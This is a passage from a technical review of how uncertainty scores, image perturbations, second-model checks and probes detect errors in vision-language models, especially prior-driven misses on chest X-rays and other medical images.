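2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, as "the film shows pneumonia" and "there is pneumonia on this film" do. A language model, or a smaller model trained to judge entailment, makes the comparisons.
3. Find the share $p_k$ of the answers in each group $k$ and compute the entropy of the shares:

$$SE = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

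The standard version weights each answer by its token probabilities. Simply counting the answers worked about as well and needs only text.

Suppose a VLM answers the question "What does this chest film show?" ten times. It answers pneumonia five times in various wordings, fluid around the lung three times and a normal film twice. The semantic entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or 1.03. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, 2.30. The agreement score is 0.5. If the answers split evenly between pneumonia and fluid, the agreement score would still be 0.5, but the semantic entropy would fall to 0.69 because the answers would have two meanings instead of three.

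Now suppose the film shows a pneumothorax and all ten answers are "normal". They form one group with a share of 1, so the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. Ten correct answers would also have zero entropy, so a referral rule that accepts low-entropy answers would accept this error too.

The grouping step can also separate answers that are consistent with each other. When asked when a television service launched, one model sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. Because the year doesn't entail the full date, the method put the answers in separate groups and wrongly indicated that the model was uncertain.

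Farquhar and colleagues tested six text-only models on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers. They also applied semantic entropy to biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people. A language model split each biography into single claims and wrote questions that each claim would answer, and GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. The same procedure could check a radiology report claim by claim, but if a model writes "no pneumothorax" out of habit and repeats it when asked, that claim would still have a semantic entropy of zero.

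Farquhar and colleagues built the method to detect confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so that another random seed could produce a different one. They explicitly exclude consistent errors that come from learning a common misconception, "lies" in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning or generalization. A prior-driven error belongs with these exclusions because the same learned expectation pushes every sample toward the same answer.

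They do argue that confabulations are a main source of errors. Their evidence is that semantic entropy beat a classifier trained on the models' internal vectors, with an AUROC of 0.790 against 0.687, even though the classifier could in principle detect other kinds of error too. This is weak evidence, since the classifier may have been poor.

### Errors that repeat every time

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that repeated sampling cannot reveal. They took a model's greedy answer to a factual question and sampled 15 more. If the greedy answer was wrong and all 15 samples matched it in meaning, they called the error self-consistent. They counted every other wrong answer as inconsistent, even if 14 of the 15 samples matched it.

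Lower sampling temperatures produce more self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, which for a yes-or-no question squares the odds between the two answers. An answer with a probability of 0.90 then comes up 98.8% of the time, and the chance that all 15 samples match it is 83%. At a temperature of 1, that chance would be 21%. Some of the wrong answers they counted as self-consistent would therefore have varied at a higher temperature.

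The researchers counted errors on science questions (SciQ) and trivia questions (TriviaQA) for nine text-only Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Repeated sampling can therefore catch a smaller share of the errors in larger models. In an invented example, a small model makes 200 inconsistent and 100 self-consistent errors, and a large one makes 80 and 100. The self-consistent share rises from a third to more than half, although total errors fall from 300 to 180.

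They then tested four families of error detector on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each test mixed right answers with only one type of error. The averages below cover the four models and both datasets.

| Detector | AUROC on self-consistent errors | AUROC on inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
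| Classifier on the model's internal vectors, trained on the other dataset | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| The same classifier, trained on the same dataset | 0.81 | 0.91 |

Semantic entropy was the best training-free detector on inconsistent errors and the worst detector on self-consistent ones. Its failure on self-consistent errors follows almost directly from their definition. If all of them score zero and 30% of right answers vary enough to score above zero, the errors look more reliable than those right answers and tie with the rest, so the AUROC is 0.35. The other detectors' results are more informative because they don't follow from the definition. Token probability was barely better than chance, and even the classifier, which needs labeled answers and access to the model's internals, lost 0.10 to 0.14 in AUROC.

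The researchers leave the cause open and mention misconceptions in the training data and biases from supervised training as possibilities. Missing knowledge could also explain some confident errors, but not all of them. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested only questions that a model could answer. They asked each question six times and kept those it got right every time, about two-thirds of TriviaQA and one-third of Natural Questions, a set based on Google searches. When they added instructions like those users write, the models got 4% to 11% of these questions wrong. In a related test, Llama-3.1-8B first gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but gave the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful and accurate.

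Between 9% and 43% of these errors came with high certainty, depending on the model, the dataset and whether certainty was measured by the probability of the first token, its lead over the second most likely token, or semantic entropy. The cutoff for "high" was the value that best separated right from wrong answers in a sample with equal numbers of each. For instruction-tuned models, 15% to 31% of the errors counted as high-certainty under semantic entropy. Certainty on errors was about the same in the larger Gemma-2-27B as in the 9-billion-parameter version.

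The 9% to 43% range is a share of errors on known facts, not of all answers. If a model knows the answers to 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong when the prompt changes, 5 to 21 of those errors would come with high certainty.

### What carries over to questions about images

Both studies used text-only models, so their percentages do not apply to VLMs. However, unanimous answers score zero with or without an image, and VLMs also make self-consistent errors, such as Qwen3-VL-32B's unanimous wrong answers on SLAKE.

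When a question involves an image, the model can misread the picture as well as misremember a fact. In *Visual Semantic Entropy*, Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested how semantic entropy behaves when this happens. They selected the ViLP images that contradict the expected answer and that Qwen2.5-VL-7B got wrong. For each image, they passed the model's final vectors for the visual tokens through its word-prediction matrix and measured how spread out the resulting probabilities were. A small spread meant a confident visual representation.

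Semantic entropy was high on wrong answers only when the visual representation was uncertain. When the representation was confident, repeated sampling kept returning the same wrong answer. A confident representation can indicate a misread image, but the test can't distinguish a misreading caused by the prior from one caused by a difficult image.

### Rewording the question and altering the image

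*VL-Uncertainty* (Zhang, Zhang and Zheng, 2024) presented the first uncertainty-based method for detecting such errors in VLMs. The method rewords the question and alters the image in ways that preserve the meaning, groups the answers and computes their entropy. In the paper's tests, it clearly outperformed earlier methods across ten VLMs and four benchmarks.

Huy and colleagues compared VL-Uncertainty with plain semantic entropy on three everyday benchmarks, and it had the higher AUROC in only 3 of 11 combinations of model and benchmark. They were promoting a rival method, but they also suggest a reason for the result. They paired several rewordings of each question with several noisy copies of its image, asked every combination, and grouped the answers by meaning. Then they measured how much of each group came from a single rewording or a single noisy copy.

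| Model | Share of a group from one rewording | Share of a group from one noisy copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 54% | 39% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 54% | 43% |
| InternVL3.5 | 48% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 | 37% | 35% |

Rewording the question changed the answer more often than adding noise did, and the difference was clear for three of the four models. A score that combines both changes therefore mostly measures sensitivity to phrasing. On ViLP, a method that rewords only the question had an AUROC of 0.515 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.540 for Gemma 3, barely better than chance.

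Rewording has more promise for errors like those in *HACK*, because the model already answered each of those questions correctly under another prompt. Confident errors are harder to catch this way because they recur after rewording more often than other errors, although most still don't recur. Simhi and colleagues compared which questions drew confident errors under different styles of prompt. On Natural Questions, with confidence measured by semantic entropy, the overlap between two styles (the questions in both sets divided by the questions in either) was 13% to 27%, compared with 4% to 10% for errors picked at random.

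Visual Semantic Entropy changes only the image. It makes ten copies with faint random noise, samples one answer for each, and groups the answers by meaning. It then picks the most typical answer $p_k$ from each group and computes

$$U = \sum_{k \neq k'} w_k w_{k'} d(p_k, p_{k'})$$

where $w_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$ and $d$ is the distance in meaning between two answers. Ten answers split evenly between "bag" and "pouch" have the same semantic entropy as ten split between "bag" and "dog", 0.69. With distances of, say, 0.3 and 0.9, $U$ would be 0.15 for the first pair and 0.45 for the second. If all ten answers are the same, $U$ is zero.

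The table shows AUROC on two ordinary benchmarks and on two sets built to expose reliance on expectations.

| Test set | Model | Semantic entropy | Visual Semantic Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA (everyday photographs) | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.702 | 0.783 |
| A-OKVQA | Gemma 3 | 0.732 | 0.778 |
| MMVet (general) | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.716 | 0.781 |
| MMVet | Gemma 3 | 0.722 | 0.778 |
| ViLP (expected answer often wrong) | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.535 | 0.650 |
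| ViLP | Gemma 3 | 0.660 | 0.665 |
| VLMs Are Biased (misleading images) | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.728 | 0.826 |
| VLMs Are Biased | Gemma 3 | 0.700 | 0.776 |

Image noise helped almost everywhere, and it helped Qwen2.5-VL most on ViLP. But both models still had their lowest scores on ViLP, where Gemma 3 gained almost nothing. A score of 0.650 means that a wrong answer looks safer than a right one in about 35% of pairs.

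It is also unclear why adding noise helps. On A-OKVQA, Huy and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.791 when they added noise only to the objects mentioned in the question or answer, and 0.752 when they added it only outside those objects. Semantic entropy without noise scored 0.702, so a good part of the benefit doesn't depend on disturbing the evidence for the answer. In the test on wrong answers with confident visual representations, noise raised entropy by only 0.08 to 0.16, and one of the four increases was not statistically significant.

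The odds formula shows why adding noise to the image may miss the errors that matter most here. For the film with an unmistakable pneumothorax, the evidence for "yes" is 500 to 1, but the model raises it to the power 0.2 and answers "no" at 14 to 1. If noise halves the evidence to 250 to 1, the odds on "no" rise to 16 to 1. The model's confidence rises from 93% to 94%, and its answers look as stable as before. Faint noise works best when the answer depends on the image, and in the worst prior-driven errors the answer hardly does. Blanking or swapping the image is a stronger test of that dependence.

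### Medical questions and damaged images

Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen (2025), in *HEDGE*, tested consistency scores on radiology questions from VQA-RAD and endoscopy questions from KvasirVQA-x1. They sampled answers to the original image and to copies with small rotations, shifts, changes in color and noise. They compared semantic entropy on the original images with VASE, which also uses the altered copies. With $s_{\text{clean}}$ and $s_{\text{noisy}}$ for the distributions of answers over the groups, the formula is

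$$\mathrm{VASE} = H\big(\mathrm{softmax}(2 s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{noisy}})\big)$$

where $H$ is entropy and softmax turns any list of numbers into shares that add up to one.

VASE and Visual Semantic Entropy can move in opposite directions on the same answers. Suppose all ten answers to the original image are "no", with the same token probabilities. If all ten answers to the altered copies are also "no", there is only one group and both scores are zero. VASE is about 0.58 if one altered copy gets a "yes", but falls to about 0.20 if seven do. That drop makes sense if a changed answer means that the original one depended on the image. Visual Semantic Entropy, applied to the answers from the altered copies, is higher with seven "yes" answers than with one, because each change counts as a sign of doubt. A team has to decide which interpretation suits its images.

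The altered images added little on these medical questions. When the researchers grouped answers by entailment, VASE's average AUROC was 0.03 higher than semantic entropy's for Med-Gemma, 0.01 higher for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.01 lower for LLaVA-Med. Gautam and colleagues treat differences of 0.01 to 0.02 as possible sampling noise. The choice of model mattered far more. On the endoscopy questions, Qwen2.5-VL often reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89, while Med-Gemma ranged from 0.52 to 0.74. Prompt wording also mattered, and answers in a single full sentence were usually the hardest to check.

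A language model judged the answers, and the researchers did not separate prior-driven errors from other errors. So a score of 0.89 on endoscopy doesn't show how many wrong "normal" readings the check would catch.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-UQBench*, tested more directly whether scores react to a poor image. They evaluated nine uncertainty scores on Kosmos-2, LLaVA, Qwen-VL and GPT-4o-mini. Using photographs taken by blind people, they checked how well each score separated clean cases from cases with a low-quality image or a vague question. Semantic entropy detected vague questions better than poor images for all four models. For GPT-4o-mini, its AUROC was 0.71 on vague questions and 0.56 on poor images.

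Wang and colleagues also damaged computer-generated pictures of simple objects. Blur made Qwen-VL wrong on 64.7% of the questions about an object's attributes, such as its color, that it had answered correctly from the clean picture. But across the models, uncertainty scores rose only weakly and inconsistently when blur caused an error, so the models often went from a right answer to a wrong one without appearing less certain. A strong prior would produce this pattern as the image evidence weakens, though they did not test that explanation.

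### Asking a second model

Another check is to ask a second model the same question and send the case to a person if the two disagree. It is less useful the more often the second model repeats the first one's errors.

In the earlier example of 1,000 invented radiographs, a threshold accepts 760 correct readings and 40 wrong ones. Suppose a second model reads the accepted films and disagrees with 10% of the correct readings.

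| Share of the 40 errors that the second model repeats | Errors still accepted | Films accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 688 | 0.6% |
| 60% | 24 | 708 | 3.4% |
| 90% | 36 | 720 | 5.0% |

If 10% of the errors repeat on the check, it removes nearly all of them, and the reviewer reads 112 more films. If 90% repeat, the reviewer reads 80 more films and catches only four errors, no better than picking films at random, so selective risk stays at 5%.

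Two of the text-only studies measured how often models repeat each other's errors. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B consistently made the same error on a question, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made that error too only 9.6% of the time. This may be partly because Llama-3.1-70B is five times larger and probably makes fewer errors. Simhi and colleagues compared models of similar size on questions that both could answer. Of the questions that at least one model got wrong, 9% to 16% were wrong for both. If the two models make equally many errors, each repeats about 17% to 28% of the other's.

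The models in *HACK* gave wrong answers to 3% to 14% of the questions whose answers they knew, depending on the prompt. Independent errors would overlap less than theirs did, so their errors are correlated, but most of them don't coincide. Even when two models miss the same question, they may give different wrong answers, and the check would still catch the error.

None of this holds for yes-or-no questions about rare findings. These questions have only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree. The models may also share the prior that caused the error, for instance because they learned from the same public datasets, one is a further-trained version of the other, or both have learned that most films are normal.

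The brain MRI study by Sabbaghziarani and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how often two VLMs make the same error. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered "no" on 80% of the lesion slices and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 96%. Both models must therefore have missed the lesion on at least 76% of the slices, which means the larger model repeated at least 95% of the smaller one's misses. When both models answer "no", their agreement gives almost no evidence that the scan is normal.

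Gemma-4-12B would be a better partner for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Gemma missed 38% of the lesion slices, so it caught between about half and three-quarters of the lesions that Qwen2.5-VL-3B missed. But Gemma answered "yes" on 47% of the healthy volunteers' slices and Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 29%, so they disagreed on at least 18% of the healthy slices. In a hospital where most scans are normal, flagging disagreements would mostly send the reviewer healthy cases.

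### Using a second model's internal vectors

Tan and colleagues also use a second model, but it doesn't write an answer of its own. It reads the question together with the first model's answer, and a small classifier turns its internal vector into an error score $s_V$. Another classifier does the same with the first model's own internal vector, giving $s_M$. The final score is a weighted average:

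$$s = (1 - \lambda)\, s_M + \lambda\, s_V$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight on the second model. The researchers choose this weight using held-out labeled answers. This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the earlier one, which stood for a model's use of the image.

Adding the second model raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86. When classifiers trained on one dataset were tested on the other, the average rose from 0.75 to 0.83. The second model also helped on inconsistent errors, but by less.

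One experiment compared four second models for Qwen2.5-7B on self-consistent errors in SciQ. Qwen2.5-7B's own classifier had an AUROC of 0.825.

| Second model | Its classifier alone | Combined with Qwen2.5-7B's own | Weight on the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |

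Tan and colleagues recommend a larger model from a different family. In their results, size appears to matter more than family. Moving from the small Llama to the large one added 0.034, while moving from Qwen to Llama added about 0.01 at either size. With Qwen2.5-72B, the best weighting gave no weight to Qwen2.5-7B's own vectors. The two models' different weaknesses explain only a small part of the gain, and the rest may come from the larger model being better at recognizing wrong answers. This helps a hospital that uses a closed VLM, because the second model's classifier needs only the text of the answer, not the closed model's internals.

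These tests do not show that the method works on VLMs, and adapting it would require giving the second model the image too. If the second model saw only the question and the answer, it could judge only whether the answer is plausible, and a prior-driven error is plausible by definition. For example, "No pneumothorax" would seem plausible for almost any chest film.

### What each check costs

The table counts the work beyond the answer that the system already has.

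| Check | Extra work per question | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 10 more answers | A model to group answers by meaning |
| Visual Semantic Entropy | 10 more answers, each to a noisy copy | The same, and a suitable noise level |
| VASE, as in *HEDGE* | 20 to 30 more answers, half of them to altered copies | The same, and token probabilities |
| A second model's answer | 1 answer from the second model | A rule for matching the two answers |
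| Second model's internal vectors | 1 pass through the second model, with no new text | Labeled answers and access to the second model's internals |

Most of the benefit of sampling comes from the first 10 to 15 samples. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on VQA-RAD, Gautam and colleagues found that taking more than 10 to 15 samples of each kind usually raised AUROC by no more than 0.01 to 0.02. Visual Semantic Entropy also levels off at about 15 samples. Semantic entropy is useless with only one sample because one answer always forms one group, but VASE already reached 0.59 to 0.75. A single altered copy is therefore a useful first check that takes little compute.

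Grouping 21 answers by comparing every pair in both directions takes 420 runs of an entailment model, though repeated wordings need only one comparison. Huy and colleagues timed the grouping and scoring at 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, and generating the VLM's answers takes most of the time.

A team can save work by running the check only on answers that the referral rule would accept, since the others go to a person anyway. For the 1,000 radiographs, semantic entropy then needs 8,000 extra answers instead of 10,000. If the confidence score already measures agreement among samples, drawing another ten from the same model adds almost no information.

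Taking more samples does not help distinguish confident errors from equally confident right answers. If a model gives a wrong answer with a probability of 0.99, ten samples include a different answer about 10% of the time, and 100 samples do so about 63% of the time. The same is true when the answer with a probability of 0.99 is right.

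## Removing or changing the image to see whether the answer depends on it

Another type of check hides part of the image, blanks it or swaps in a different one, then compares the new answer and its confidence with the original. An answer that depends on the image should change or lose confidence, while a prior-driven answer should stay much the same.

In the odds formula, hiding the evidence sets $L$ to about 1, so the model falls back on its prior odds. For the film with an unmistakable pneumothorax, those odds are 49 to 1 in favor of "no". A model that gives the line its full weight answers "yes" with 91% confidence, and it should switch to "no" when the line is hidden. A model that raises $L$ to the power 0.2 answers "no" with 93% confidence, and it still answers "no" when the line is hidden.

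Hiding part of a clear film doesn't change a correct "no" either, so an unchanged answer may be right or wrong. The methods differ mainly in how they deal with this ambiguity.

### The VAUQ score

The pilot test on ViLP, in which ordinary scores failed on images that contradict expectations, led Park and colleagues to build VAUQ, short for vision-aware uncertainty quantification. It starts from the entropy of the model's token probabilities, averaged over the $M$ tokens of the answer:

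$$H(y \mid v,t) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{w} p(w \mid y_{<i}, v, t)\,\ln p(w \mid y_{<i}, v, t)$$

Here $w$ runs over the vocabulary and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before token $i$. The entropy is zero if the model puts all the probability on one option at every token, and it grows as the probability spreads over more options.

VAUQ then estimates which parts of the image the model relied on. Attention weights inside a language model set how much each token draws on the others. VAUQ adds up the weights from the answer to each visual token over a band of middle layers (10 to 25 in LLaVA-1.5-7B) and treats the top $K$ percent of visual tokens as the key regions. It blocks attention to those tokens and computes the entropy again. The increase is the image-information score:

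$$IS = H(y \mid v_{\text{masked}}, t) - H(y \mid v, t)$$

The final score subtracts a multiple of this from the plain entropy, and a higher value means that the answer is more likely to be wrong:

$$s = H(y \mid v,t) - \alpha\, IS = (1+\alpha)\,H(y \mid v,t) - \alpha\, H(y \mid v_{\text{masked}}, t)$$

The second form shows that a model earns a low (good) score by being certain with the key regions and uncertain without them.

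Suppose a photograph shows a bowl of pears and the question is which fruit the bowl holds. The model gives "pear" a probability of 0.85, "apple" 0.10 and "orange" 0.05. With the bowl hidden, the probabilities become 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30. In a second photograph, a spoon lies beside a plate and the question is which utensil it is. The model gives "fork" 0.93, "knife" 0.04 and "spoon" 0.03. With the key region hidden, the probabilities become 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. All these probabilities are invented, but $\alpha = 0.6$ is the value Park and colleagues used for LLaVA-1.5-7B on ViLP.

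| Answer | Entropy with the image | Entropy with key regions hidden | Image-information score | VAUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pear" (grounded, right) | 0.52 | 1.09 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| "Fork" (prior-driven, wrong) | 0.30 | 0.23 | −0.07 | 0.34 |

Entropy alone makes "fork" look like the safer answer. VAUQ ranks it as the less safe one because the model's confidence in "fork" was just as high when the region where the fork should be was hidden.

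### Results on ViLP and elsewhere

The table gives the AUROC on ViLP, in percent, for VAUQ and for whichever of the eight other scores did best with each model.

| Model | VAUQ | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 77.0 | 63.7 (semantic entropy) |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 69.5 | 63.5 (semantic entropy) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.1 | 61.3 (Contextual Lens) |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 65.2 | 67.4 (VL-Uncertainty) |

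Contextual Lens measures how closely the model's internal vectors for the answer match those for some part of the image. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best competing method that samples several answers was VL-Uncertainty, at 57.9. VAUQ's large gain comes from one old model family, and on the newer models it is slightly ahead or slightly behind.

Splitting ViLP into images that match the expected answer and images that contradict it shows what each half of the score contributes.

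| Score | LLaVA-1.5-7B, expected | LLaVA-1.5-7B, contradicting | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, expected | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, contradicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 83.2 | 48.4 | 68.4 | 44.5 |
| Image-information score | 60.9 | 75.2 | 56.5 | 63.0 |
| VAUQ | 83.6 | 70.4 | 68.1 | 60.1 |

On images that contradict the model's prior, the image-information score works better alone, and adding entropy lowers performance by 3 to 5 points. On images that match the prior, the image-information score is weaker than entropy. A system doesn't know in advance which kind of image it has, so VAUQ combines the two scores as a compromise, with $\alpha$ setting the balance between them.

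Park and colleagues call the method training-free, but they tuned $\alpha$ and $K$ on held-out questions, separately for each model and dataset. The chosen $\alpha$ ranged from 0.1, which is nearly plain entropy, to 2.0, and $K$ ranged from 20% to 80%. The settings seem to transfer in the one case with published numbers. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 72.3 on CVBench, a test of spatial and counting skills, with values picked on MMVet, and 73.2 with values picked for CVBench itself.

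VAUQ's score depends only modestly on which part of the image it hides. On VisualCoT, where people marked the evidence for each answer, LLaVA-1.5-7B reached 78.6 when VAUQ hid the marked region, 77.8 when it used attention to find the region, 75.2 when it blanked the whole image and 73.3 when it hid random patches. A team that can get token probabilities but not attention weights would therefore lose little by blanking the whole image. VAUQ is also fast because it doesn't generate any new text. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, it took 0.73 seconds per ViLP question, against 7.05 for semantic entropy and 13.6 for VL-Uncertainty.

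### When hiding the evidence makes the model surer

VAUQ compares amounts of uncertainty and does not account for which answer the model rates most likely. This is a problem when the prior is very strong, as it is for rare diseases. Here is the score for the film with the unmistakable line, again with $\alpha = 0.6$, assuming that hiding the line returns the model fully to its prior.

| How the model uses the line | Answer | Answer with the line hidden | Entropy before and after | VAUQ |
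|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight (right) | Yes, 91% | No, 98% | 0.30, 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Power of 0.2 (wrong) | No, 93% | No, 98% | 0.24, 0.10 | 0.33 |

The first model detected the pneumothorax and changed its answer completely when the line was removed, which is strong evidence that it relied on the image. But it was more certain of its second answer than its first, so its image-information score is negative, and a threshold on VAUQ would accept the missed pneumothorax before the correct detection.

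Real models don't always behave like this. On ViLP's contradicting images, the image-information score ranked right answers above wrong ones much more often than not, so hiding the key regions there probably lowered the models' confidence instead of producing a confident default answer. Park and colleagues did not test VAUQ on yes-or-no questions about rare findings, where the arithmetic looks worst. Checking whether the answer itself changes would avoid this mistake but has other problems.

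### Training a probe with blacked-out images

In *Grounded or Guessing?*, Khanmohammadi and colleagues use the missing image only during training. Their method, blind-image contrastive ranking (BICR), trains a probe, a small neural network that reads the internal vector of a VLM and outputs a confidence score. The VLM itself doesn't change. Training works as follows:

1. Run the VLM on a question with its image, and save the final-layer vector at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins.
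2. Run it again with the same question and a solid black image of the same size, and save that vector too.
3. Label the model's answer to the real image as right or wrong.
4. Train one probe on both vectors, with a loss that has three parts.

The first two parts of the loss push the score for the real image towards 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. The third applies only to the $n_+$ right answers and compares the score with the real image, $p_i$, to the score with the black one, $b_i$:

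$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i\ \text{right}} \max\big(0,\ \gamma - (p_i - b_i)\big)$$

If the margin $\gamma$ is 0.2 and the probe scores a right answer 0.85 with the image and 0.80 without it, the penalty is 0.15. If the scores are 0.85 and 0.50, the penalty is zero. Wrong answers have no such penalty, because there is no basis for deciding which of their two scores should be higher.

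Once trained, the probe needs only the real image. Ideally, when a VLM answers from its prior, its internal vector resembles the one it would have had with a black image, and the probe has learned to give such vectors low scores. Running BICR therefore takes as little compute as any other probe, but it doesn't test whether a given answer depends on the image. Khanmohammadi and colleagues state that they use the gap between the two vectors to predict correctness, not to measure grounding.

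The probes were trained on 20,000 questions about everyday photographs from the GQA dataset and tested on 30,514 questions from GQA and other sources, including medical images, financial charts and college-level problems. Averaged over five open-weight VLMs, BICR had an AUROC of 78.6% and a calibration error of 7.1%. It beat the seven other scores on both averages, with the highest AUROC for every model and the lowest calibration error for three of the five.

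These are good results for a score that needs only one pass through the model, and training on one dataset and testing on others is a demanding setup. But the pooled average is weighted towards familiar material. GQA questions make up 41% of the test, questions about whether an object is in a photograph 29%, and medical questions 15%. The average also doesn't separate prior-driven errors from other errors.

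A probe could also satisfy the ranking term by learning to recognize blackness, since a black image is very easy to tell from a photograph. That wouldn't help it catch a missed pneumothorax, because the chest film isn't black, and the VLM's vector may carry plenty of information about the film even when the answer doesn't depend on the one line that shows the pneumothorax. Training on images with only the relevant region hidden would give the probe a harder task, but it would require marked regions for thousands of images.

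### Disturbing medical images instead of hiding them

Vision-amplified semantic entropy (VASE), the second input to hallucination-aware calibration, applies a milder version of the idea to medical images. It alters the image instead of hiding it, and treats a different answer on the altered copies as a sign that the original answer depended on the image.

This score fails when the model's answer never changes. A model that answers "no pneumothorax" to the original image and to every altered copy scores zero, the safest possible score, while one that always answers "yes" to the original and "no" to most of the copies scores slightly above zero. That may be one reason VASE added so little to plain semantic entropy when Gautam and colleagues tested it on medical questions.

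### An audit of chest X-ray models

The methods above score single answers, but Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) used similar interventions to audit whole models in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. The June 2026 version of the paper covered nine systems and 2,575 yes-or-no questions. Most asked whether a finding is present in a chest X-ray, and 723 asked whether a sentence from a report, often with an error inserted, describes the X-ray correctly.

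Each question stayed the same while the image took up to four forms:

- the original film
- a film from another patient with the same label for the finding
- the original with a black rectangle over the region that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding
- the original with a rectangle of the same size in the corner farthest from that region

Only 452 questions had a marked region, and the finding was present in all of them. The table shows accuracy on all questions and the share of answers that were right on the original film but changed.

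| System | Accuracy | Changed: marked region hidden | Changed: corner hidden | Changed: same-label swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 66.2% | 33.2% | 4.0% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5 | 64.7% | 24.5% | 9.7% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 62.9% | 17.5% | 9.9% | 21.3% |
| MedGemma-27B, text only | 60.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| RAD-DINO, image only | 58.8% | 6.4% | 0.5% | 17.9% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 55.3% | 33.5% | 5.6% | 23.5% |
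| LLaVA-Med-7B | 51.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, text only | 45.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 43.0% | 40.0% | 44.0% | 15.5% |

Two of the nine models never received an image. RAD-DINO is an image encoder with a simple classifier for each finding, and it doesn't read the question. LLaVA-Med-7B received the images but answered "yes" to practically everything. Mistral's two figures for hidden regions are based on only 25 answers, and its answers changed as readily when the rectangle was in the wrong place, so the researchers call it unstable. The other five count as using the image.

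Gemma-4-26B, the best system, beat the text-only MedGemma-27B by 5.7 points on the questions that both answered. MedGemma-27B outscored MedGemma-1.5-4B and LLaVA-Med-7B, two medical models that were given the films. Mistral, with 119 billion parameters, was statistically indistinguishable from the text-only DeepSeek model with 7 billion.

Lotfinia and colleagues have since revised the audit, and some of the June results did not hold up. The version available at the start of October 2026 leaves out GPT-5 and tests eight open-weight systems on 2,548 questions. The text-only model's accuracy drops to 55.3%, and Gemma's lead over it on shared questions grows from 5.7 to 14.1 points. A change in the questions probably explains much of this. The June set appears to count 100 normal films as cases with a finding present, while the revised set asks whether those films show any acute abnormality and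 expects "no". The text-only model answers "yes" to 93% of questions about findings, so it would get nearly all of those 100 wrong.

The revision also changed the comparison with radiologists. In the June version, the text-only model's score was statistically indistinguishable from a board-certified radiologist's on 80 cases. The finding was present in all 80, so LLaVA-Med, which always answered "yes", scored 100%. On the revision's balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

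The broader point still holds after these corrections. On the 452 questions with a marked region, the text-only model still scores 91.8%, ahead of every multimodal system that uses the image. On the questions that need the image, though, every such system beats it in balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on "yes" and "no" cases), with Gemma ahead by 10.4 points and MedGemma-1.5-4B by 4.6. These models do read the films, then, but not very well.

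### What a swapped film should change

The June audit treats the same-label swap as a test of whether a model uses patient-specific evidence, and it calls the share of answers that change "image-contingent". This is an odd measure, because a perfect reader would score 0%, the same as a model given no image. If the swap replaces a film showing a pneumothorax with another patient's film that also shows one, the right answer is "yes" both times, so the perfect reader would not change it.

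The answers that change are mistakes, so when 19.6% of Gemma's right answers changed, Gemma was wrong on about a fifth of the replacement films. These changes show that the image affects the answer, since a text-only model can't make such mistakes, but a higher percentage isn't better. The June paper mentions in its limitations that a swap to a film without the finding would complement this one.

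The revised version adds that swap, replacing a film that shows the finding with one that doesn't, or the reverse. A perfect reader should change every answer. The share of answers that change under this swap, minus the share that change under the same-label swap, equals the sensitivity plus the specificity minus 1 on the replacement films. This difference is 100% for a perfect reader and 0% for any model that ignores the image.

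| System | Changed: same label | Changed: opposite label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reader | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Any model that ignores the image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RAD-DINO | 17.7 | 59.5 | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3 | 53.6 | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9 | 53.5 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7 | 48.4 | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6 | 15.0 | 1.4 |

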